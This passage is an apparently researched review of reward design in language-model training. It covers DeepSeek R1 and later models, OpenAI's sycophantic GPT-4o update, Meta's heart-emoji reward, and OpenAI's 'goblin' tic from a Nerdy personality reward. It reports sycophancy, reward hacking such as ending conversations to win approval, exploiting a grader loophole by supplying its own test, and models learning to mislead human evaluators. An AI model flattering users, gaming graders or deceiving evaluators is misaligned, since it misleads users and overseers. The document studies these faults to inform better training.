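The language term, by contrast, can make up for a lower score from the judge. If two answers to a general request both use the right format, one that scores 2.0 for helpfulness with all its reasoning in the target language gets a higher total reward (3.0) than one that scores 2.2 with 70% of its reasoning in that language (2.9). In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this term stopped the reasoning from drifting between languages but slightly lowered programming performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read.

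### Rising reward, falling programming performance

DeepSeek kept the judged phase short because it had found that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. Its evidence is a chart in the paper's supplement, where the helpfulness model's score trends upwards during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, declines. DeepSeek does not say which run the chart shows or how that run relates to the 400-step limit.

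The chart is good evidence that a helpfulness reward can damage a skill it does not measure, but weaker evidence of reward hacking. A policy could improve at general requests while losing programming skill, since both depend on the same parameters. Distinguishing this from reward hacking would require a reference judge's scores on the general requests. Gao and colleagues tracked scores of this kind in their overoptimisation experiments.

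DeepSeek did not use learned reward models to score either final answers or intermediate steps on reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning and because retraining them would take substantial computation and complicate the training process. R1's helpfulness model has the same architecture as R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, so the repeated retraining that Wolf and colleagues tested on tiny models would take a great deal of computation here. DeepSeek also excluded mathematical proofs from the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine.

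DeepSeek did use a judge to select some of the 600,000 reasoning examples: V3 compared answers with reference solutions. This filter can let wrong answers through, but it doesn't give the policy repeated chances to learn which answers pass.

### A KL penalty with a moving anchor

A strong KL penalty might have limited the damage from a longer judged phase, but R1's penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. In the first reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, because a policy that trains for thousands of steps may need to move far from where it began. The penalty therefore restrained the policy's movement since the last replacement, but not its total movement.

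DeepSeek says that the final stage kept most of the first stage's settings, with a lower sampling temperature as the main difference. The anchor was therefore probably still replaced every 400 steps, although DeepSeek does not confirm this. If the count began at the start of the stage, the replacements would fall at steps 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600. The judged rewards began after step 1,300, so the anchor would have been a policy from before the change for the next 300 steps, and a policy already trained on the judged rewards for the last 100.

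### What the schedule can take credit for

The late start reduced the policy's exposure to the judge. If the final stage kept the earlier batches of 32 prompts with 16 answers each, the reward models scored at most 204,800 answers in 400 steps. Over the full 1,700 steps, the limit would have been 870,400. The true numbers are lower because the prompts still included reasoning questions, which the reward models did not score.

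But training on judged rewards can go wrong within 400 steps. In the experiments with planted biases by Wang, Hao and colleagues, four of the six exploits took hold before step 400. With a weak medical judge, Mahmoud and colleagues saw quality level off by step 250. Steps differ in size between experiments, so the comparison is rough, but the safe number of steps seems to depend on the judge.

DeepSeek published scores from before and after both reinforcement-learning stages. The first stage had no preference rewards.

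| Benchmark | Scored by | First stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | model judge | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | model judge | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |
| Codeforces rating | test cases | 1534 → 1687 | 1746 → 2029 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | known answers | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |

Scores on the two judge-scored benchmarks changed little in the first stage and rose sharply in the final one, so the preference rewards probably caused much of the increase. Some of the increase may reflect the choice of test, because the helpfulness labels came from Arena-Hard's instructions. Votes by people are better evidence that users liked the result, and a week after its release, R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site.

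The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points over the whole final stage, rather than declining as in the chart. But without a score from step 1,300, nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether the last 400 steps increased or reduced that gain.

The paper also has no comparison run that differs only in its schedule. The judged phase was both short and late, and these could have different effects. A short phase gives the policy fewer chances to find a flaw in the judge. A late phase lets the policy learn to reason first, but leaves no later training to correct habits it picks up from the judge. The Tülu 3 recipe uses the opposite order. R1's training also introduced general requests at the same time as the new rewards, which makes their effects hard to separate.

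### Longer judged training in later models

DeepSeek moved away from this schedule within a year. For the model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it merged reasoning, agent tasks and training on human preferences into one reinforcement-learning stage lasting thousands of steps. A judge model scores the general tasks using a separate rubric for each prompt. DeepSeek merged the training because successive stages can make a model forget earlier skills. Mixing the tasks should help protect programming from the decline seen in R1's chart, but it doesn't keep the judge's scores accurate.

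V3.2 also gives less weight to a judge's small distinctions than R1 did, because it calculates the advantage as the score minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. If three answers score 5.0 and one scores 5.1, their advantages are −0.025 and 0.075. For a maths problem with one right answer in four, the advantages are −0.25 and 0.75, ten times as large. Noise in the judge's scores therefore moves the policy less than it did under R1's formula. However, rescaling the judge's scores now changes the size of the updates, with a wider scale producing larger ones. DeepSeek also found that the best strength of the KL penalty varies by domain, and that maths sometimes does better without one.

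Moonshot, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, combined judged and verifiable rewards differently for K2. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model judges its own answers to open-ended requests by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. Moonshot keeps training the model as a critic during the run, using K2's latest answers to questions that a program can check. The judged reward therefore changes continually during the run, and updating it requires no human labelling. The method's weakness is that learning which solution to an equation is right may not help the critic much in choosing the better poem, and Moonshot gives no figures on this.

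K2's training limits the judged rewards in several ways:

- Two of the rubrics target known tricks. An answer must not open by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good answer. The second rule would count against the self-justifying text that fooled the reference judge in the Meta and Yale experiment.

- A separate check looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed the instructions.

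- Each type of task has a maximum length. Training cuts off longer answers and penalises them, which limits padding.

- An additional loss trains the policy on hand-picked examples, so the rewards are not the only influence on its answers.

Moonshot does not measure what each limit contributes. The rules meant to stop one way of pleasing the judge also discourage disclaimers and hedging, and the rubrics favour a single clear answer. Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may therefore sound more certain than it should.

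K2's restraint on movement is looser than R1's. For each answer, the training loss is

( r − mean − τ · log( π / π_old ) )²

where π_old is the policy that wrote the current batch and τ sets the strength of the restraint. The loss reaches zero when log(π/π_old) equals (r − mean)/τ, so a larger τ means a smaller move for the same reward. But the anchor advances with every batch, and nothing in this formula limits how far the policy drifts over the whole run. K2 is no longer Moonshot's newest model, since the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) introduces a successor.

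In DeepSeek's next generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself judges answers against rubrics, replacing separate reward models that output a single number. The policy also receives reinforcement learning to improve as a judge. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust and needs few human annotations, but its description of the method includes no measurements. Such measurements matter because a model trained on its own verdicts failed in Zhou's experiment. V4 may not fail the same way, since it is also trained to judge.

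V4 also limits where judged rewards apply. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models, each with rewards for its own field, and then merges them by distillation instead of a final round of mixed reinforcement learning. The final model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. A judged reward that harms one specialist's programming should do little damage to the final model's code, because the final model learns to code from a separate programming specialist. But if the specialist for general requests has learned to exploit its judge, the final model will learn the same exploit by imitation, even though no judge scores its answers during distillation.

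## GPT-4o in April 2025: a user-feedback reward added to the mix

R1's training never gave one answer both a correctness score and a judge's score. When several rewards apply to the same answer, each new one reduces the influence of the rest. OpenAI cited this effect as part of its explanation for a failed update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

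### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers often study a narrower behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), for example, defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed in the prompt.

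OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, it runs new post-training, often testing many small adjustments separately before combining them. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and data freshness, among others. These included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The mix of rewards therefore changed between updates to the same model, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it changed during a training run.

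In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. It did not publish the reward weights or describe the primary signal. It also did not isolate a single cause, which would have required retraining the model without some of the changes.

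Other accounts put more of the blame on user feedback. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from April 29, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

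The new reward probably doesn't explain all of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If the additional reward first appeared in the April update, it cannot have caused the sycophancy in GG. User approval may have influenced GG in another way. According to the April 29 statement, OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing The Wall Street Journal, also reports that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices in millions of side-by-side comparisons.

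Going back to an earlier version repairs a model more thoroughly than dropping a reward and training further, because it discards everything the policy learned from the update. But it also restores the earlier version's faults. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further than GG because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

### How one reward dilutes another

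Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of a quality score and an approval score, where w is the weight on approval:

reward = (1 − w) · quality + w · approval

A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval. A flattering answer to the same prompt scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
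| 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The order flips when the weight on approval reaches about 0.29. Above that, training makes the flattering answer more likely. If the developer keeps quality at its full weight of 1 and adds approval on top, the order still flips once the weight on approval reaches 0.4, which is the same share of the total (0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29).

The weight at which two answers swap places depends on how far apart they are:

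w = quality gap / (quality gap + approval gap)

In the example this is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. If the candid answer were better by only 0.02, the flip would happen at about 0.04. A small weight on approval can therefore leave clear cases unchanged while deciding most of the close ones, which are common when a policy already writes good answers.

Changes can also pass separate tests but fail together. Suppose two new rewards each have a weight of 0.15, and both score the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.65 when either reward is added alone, but adding both lowers the weight on quality to 0.7, and the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68. OpenAI's changes may have combined differently, since fresher data and memory are not rewards, and the company has not published its formula.

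### Meta's test of a similar reward

Meta has published a comparison with known reward weights. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart emoji, which happens to about one reply in a thousand. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on this reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, so the combined reward differed between versions.

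| | No approval reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions from users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell because its share of the total weight dropped from 70% to 54% in the third version, although its own weight stayed the same. The mechanism differs slightly from the one in the worked example because each reward had its own set of prompts. Approval could therefore affect helpfulness only through the policy's shared parameters, as in R1's training.

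The "bye" figures are a case of reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the third version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. OpenAI's testers found the opposite fault in GPT-4o, which was too eager to keep the conversation going. The habits a policy learns from an approval reward seem to depend on when people use the feedback button, which a developer may not know in advance.

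Han and colleagues suggest counting approval only when the helpfulness score is high. In the worked example, with approval weighted at 0.4, requiring a helpfulness score of at least 0.7 would remove the flattering answer's credit for approval and cut its reward from 0.72 to 0.36. The threshold helps only if flattery cannot easily raise the helpfulness score.

### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. They covered maths, coding, chat and personality. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it.

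The next check was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives small groups of users different versions and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a handful of candidates reached this stage and that one, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also tried the update, and some had doubts, but the two accounts differ on what those doubts were. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were more concerned about tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because users had liked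 it, a decision it later called wrong.

An A/B test that measures approval cannot check a reward built from approval, because both depend on the same opinion. In the worked example, the flattering answer wins on approval by 0.9 to 0.4 at any weight, so the test result improves as training pushes the policy further towards flattery. The test is still useful for checking whether the reward model predicts how real users will react. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in heart reactions. But the version that won Meta's A/B test was also the one with visible reward hacking.

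Counting how many users return is a partly independent check, since it records what people do rather than how they rate an answer, but it also fails if people return for the flattery. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, so the two measures probably overlap. A real check must be one that flattery does not influence, such as a test of whether the model corrects users' mistakes, or a careful reading by people who know what to look for. Of the evidence OpenAI had, the testers' impressions came closest to this.

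It is less obvious why the public disliked a model that the test users had preferred. A model can do well on average even if a minority of users object strongly, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the complaints as coming from ChatGPT's most vocal users. Praise may also please people at first and irritate them after a few days. OpenAI supported this second explanation in its first statement, saying it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

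### What became of the promised changes

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add an "alpha" phase for volunteers in some cases, and announce even subtle updates.

The clearest follow-up came with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward in training. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

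These are large improvements, but the new reward is also scored by a judge. OpenAI does not say whether the grader used in training also produced the test results. If it did, the offline comparison has the same weakness as the A/B test.

Later documents show that OpenAI continued the testing. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* reports that OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after complaints, adding touches such as "Good question", and said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety evaluations. For GPT-5.3 Instant, it introduced simulated multi-turn conversations and said it would investigate differences between its offline evaluations and online testing. Such tests measure faults that someone has already identified, so a sycophancy score would not have picked up the creature metaphors that OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" personality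 later encouraged.

It is less clear what happened to the thumbs reward. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop rewarding approval. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, but that it still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

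Users' attachment to GPT-4o also made it hard to withdraw. OpenAI tried to replace it with GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash, and scheduled its retirement for February 13, 2026.

### Human judges and persuasive wrong answers

People can approve of a bad answer because it flatters them or because they believe it. The best-known experiment on the second problem predates the GPT-4o update. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to recognise. They chose tasks with known answers so that they could compare people's verdicts with the truth.

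In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The team trained it with PPO against one of two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model of similar size wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for the simple checks that people tend to run. The reward stayed fixed during each run.

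The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had the story and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Answers people approved | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
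| Story questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was unearned. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so neither group had become careless. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong options. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

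Two years later, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the training set-up. The reward models never received the story. The policy received only the beginning, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases, by GPT-4o's assessment. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not be used to check its answers, so the main thing left to reward was persuasiveness. The set-up also cut off about a third of the prompts in the programming task.

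The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning and the full story for both policy and reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full text. They did not repeat the other two set-ups or the study with people. Their result shows that this kind of training can improve correctness when the models have the information they need, but not whether the remaining wrong answers become easier to spot.

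Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They mentioned neither choice in the original paper and presented their set-up as ordinary practice, so the critics seem right to object to that claim. The measurements of the human judges are still evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained this way.

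The critics accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback, but they distinguish such feedback from the judgments of paid annotators. The flaw in the experiment may even make it a better model of user feedback than of paid annotation. An annotator can be given the source and the time to read it, but someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a business plan often cannot check the answer before rating it.

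## OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality reward: effects beyond its setting and after its removal

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed ChatGPT's behaviour in ordinary conversations, where its user-feedback reward came from. A later OpenAI reward applied only to an optional chat personality called Nerdy, but the habit it encouraged also appeared elsewhere. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor, and OpenAI rewarded that style in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, reports that the reward also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users had noticed, such as "sensible little goblin".

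OpenAI says the habit began with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, but may have started earlier. It removed the reward after launching GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The reward therefore changed between models, and OpenAI describes no change to it during a training run.

### How OpenAI noticed

Users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. The check included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had seen them a few times and asked to include them. After the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming at the time. It does not give the starting rates.

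The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's prompt asks for playful language, which explains part of the difference. But use of the words had also grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training contributed too.

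### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The Nerdy reward stood out among the reward signals because it tended to score answers with either word higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

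Comparing answers to the same task helps separate the effect of mentioning goblins from the effect of the task itself. For example, a request for a fantasy story invites goblins, and the answers may score unusually high or low for reasons unrelated to goblins. GRPO uses a similar comparison to calculate advantages, though OpenAI does not name its training method.

The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not answers. A dataset where creature answers led by 0.01 points counts as much as one where they led by two, so the figure measures how consistent the preference was across datasets but not how strong it was.

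The comparison also doesn't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the scores. Answers with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the reward would then have favoured them even without the word. Replacing the word and rescoring the same answers would settle this, but OpenAI reports no such test. The policy learns the word either way, because training that reinforces high-scoring answers also reinforces the features they share, as in Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments with planted biases.

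The fix depends on which explanation is right. If the judge gave higher scores for the word itself, OpenAI could correct the judge. If the word merely tended to appear in playful responses, another reward for playfulness could produce the same tic or a new one.

### The same growth without the reward

The audit explained why the words spread under the Nerdy prompt but not why they appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model used them during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose in nearly the same proportion in both cases, although only answers written under the prompt received the reward. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

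Mentions can grow by the same factor with and without the prompt even if their rates are very different. For example, they might rise from 2% to 10% of answers with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.1% without it. A change to parameters that all prompts share could have this effect. Adding 1.6 to a word's logit, for instance, makes the word about five times as likely in any context where it is rare.

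Figures from ChatGPT look less even. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, which takes its figures from OpenAI's chart, reports that mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly. They fell under Efficient and Professional. For the default personality, PC Gamer gives a rise of 64%, while *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026) gives a fall of 3.2%. By either figure, mentions changed far less under the default than under Nerdy.

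OpenAI does not explain why these figures differ from the equal growth it saw in training. Real conversations cover different topics from training tasks, and other changes between the two models may have made the words rarer in some styles. The equal growth is still good evidence that the habit spread from one prompt to another during training, but it does not mean that most users saw a similar increase.

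### How reused answers kept the habit going

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit into later training:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of them contain a creature metaphor.
2. The policy writes more answers of this kind during reinforcement learning.
3. OpenAI reuses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is shown.
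4. The model that learns from them uses the metaphor more readily.

The last two steps can happen without a reward, because fine-tuning makes every token of an example more likely, including a stray "goblin". If an example no longer includes the Nerdy prompt, the model learns the word as part of its ordinary style. OpenAI does not say whether the reused answers kept their prompts.

Other developers also train models on earlier models' answers, as DeepSeek did with R1. Selecting answers for correctness would not remove a tic like this, because a correct answer can still mention a goblin.

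OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

The habit seems to have continued after the reward was removed, but the timing makes the evidence less clear. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so some of its own reinforcement learning may have used the Nerdy reward. OpenAI does not say whether it did. The examples in the fine-tuning data are a plausible source of the habit, but it is impossible to tell from the published account how much of it came from them.

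### What each fix changed

OpenAI made four changes, which acted on different parts of the problem.

| Change | What it acted on | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March | the prompt behind most mentions in ChatGPT | the model's parameters |
| Removed the reward | the incentive in later training | habits and examples from earlier training |
| Filtered creature words from the training data | imitation of earlier answers | tics that the filter does not cover |
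| Told GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid creatures | behaviour in one product | the model's parameters |

Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 without any retraining. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned as rarely as everyone else did, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI's chart shows a drop at that point, but the drop is not evidence that the model had lost its tendency to mention goblins.

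The instruction in Codex became public before its explanation. On April 28, Willison (2026) quoted the instruction, which told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* notes that it appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to mention these creatures again.

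PC Gamer calls the instruction a band-aid and doubts that OpenAI addressed the root cause. The criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, because the instruction did not change the model's parameters. For later models, OpenAI had made more fundamental repairs by removing the reward and filtering the data. But its account gives no results from a model trained entirely after those repairs, so it does not show how well they worked.

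### A controlled test with small models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, asked why some habits appear only under the system prompt used in training while others spread to other prompts. They fine-tuned small open models to imitate answers that mentioned goblins, always under one system prompt and without any reward, and then tested them under other prompts.

When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed there. The share of answers with a goblin was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others, on average. The results changed when the model had already learned the habit under its default prompt. These are averages over three non-default prompts:

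| Goblin training | Mentions under the chosen prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Chosen prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default prompt, then chosen prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In a fresh model, training under the chosen prompt had almost no effect under other prompts. In a model already trained under the default prompt, training under the chosen prompt raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits the second half of OpenAI's explanation. If training on reused answers had made goblins part of the model's default style, further training under the Nerdy prompt could have had much wider effects.

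Taken alone, the 0.4% would count against OpenAI's claim that the Nerdy reward spread the habit directly, but reinforcement learning may behave differently. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems, under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. A loophole in the grader let the model supply its own test. The model exploited the loophole in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and in 42–55% under three other prompts, including one that told it not to hack the reward. The experiment is only partly comparable to training a chat personality, because the reward came from a faulty mechanical check rather than a judge and every test used programming problems. Still, it shows that a habit learned by reinforcement under one prompt can spread almost completely to others.

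Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to confine such habits, using a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version under the default prompt only, leaving it freer to change under the training prompt. They applied it to goblin training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", from which the habit normally spreads widely. In the Qwen3 model, mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%.

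In the programming experiment, the penalty cut use of the loophole to at most 0.2% and kept most of the accuracy gain. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the hacking, but it erased most of that gain.

A developer could use the new penalty to keep the default style steady while rewarding a playful personality. This would work only if the starting model did not already have the habit of mentioning goblins. If the model had been fine-tuned on examples full of goblins, the penalty would help preserve that habit.

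### Other explanations and missing evidence

OpenAI argues that if the goblins were just an internet trend, they would have appeared more evenly across ChatGPT instead of clustering in one personality. andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, finds this reasonable but insufficient, because the vocabulary can still come from internet culture. Ace Linguist (2026) considers whether social media posts in the training data made the words more common, and suspects that a casual tone brings them out, but concludes that this is guesswork without data for each model. These ideas are compatible with OpenAI's, since pretraining could have made "goblin" a natural choice for a playful metaphor, and the reward could then have made the model use it more often. OpenAI does not explain why its reward scored creature jokes higher than other kinds of joke.

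An early outside test seemed to point away from reinforcement learning as the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, written just before OpenAI's explanation appeared, put a few simple questions to several GPT models and found few mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 never mentioned one when asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The piece took such results as evidence against an effect of training on human feedback and leaned slightly towards coding personas as the trigger.

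However, ten answers are too few to rule out a rare habit. If 1% of answers mentioned a goblin, ten in a row would contain none about 90% of the time. The comparison site Arena provides better outside evidence. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena confirmed from its own traffic that newer GPT models used such words more, with no instruction suppressing them. Arena's data cannot show what caused the increase.

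Only OpenAI can check the rest of the explanation. It has not published the absolute rates, the number of datasets in the audit, the size of the reward's preference or the weight of the reward in training. Mother Jones describes high rankings from human evaluators, but OpenAI does not say in its account whether people or a model judged the Nerdy style. The most useful missing evidence would be two comparison runs, one without the Nerdy reward and one with the reward but without the reused answers. These would separate direct transfer from the effect of the data.

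*The goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed this case only because the habit was the use of a single noun that anyone could search for. A change in how often a model uses its tools, or in how confident it sounds, could spread in the same way and attract much less attention. The essay also claims that these less visible cases are probably much more common, which is a guess. But OpenAI's audit did depend on someone noticing the habit first, since it could compare answers with and without "goblin" only after someone had identified the word.

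## Scoring criteria rewritten while the model trains

OpenAI removed its "Nerdy" reward only after the goblins had spread to other prompts and into later training data. Other developers have tried to respond faster by changing the scoring criteria while the policy is still training, usually within a single run. Their methods usually keep the same judge and change only the rubric it applies, whereas retraining a reward model changes the scorer.

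### When criteria stop separating answers

When every answer to a prompt meets the rubric's criteria, GRPO has no differences to learn from, a problem researchers call reward saturation. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoRubrics* that GRPO also has no differences to learn from early in training, when the criteria are so hard that every answer fails them.

Suppose each of eight answers has the same probability p of meeting a criterion, independently of the others. The criterion separates the answers unless all eight meet it or none does:

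chance of a difference = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

At p = 50% the chance is 99%. It falls to 34% when p is 95% or 5%, and to 8% when p is 99% or 1%. A criterion is therefore most useful while the policy meets it about half the time, and becomes much less useful once the policy has learned to meet it almost every time.

How often answers tie as training proceeds depends on how the judge scores them. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared writing from an untrained model with writing from a policy trained for 120 steps on fixed rubrics. When the judge used a checklist, the share of prompts on which all the answers tied rose from 19% to 53%. When it scored on a continuous scale, the share fell from 50% to 34%.

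One response is to keep the criteria but change how much each one counts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) notes that a criterion's points reflect its importance, not how well it separates the current answers. The paper borrows a model from educational testing, in which the probability that an answer meets a criterion is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the answer's quality, b is the criterion's difficulty and a is how sharply the criterion distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A network estimates a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion.

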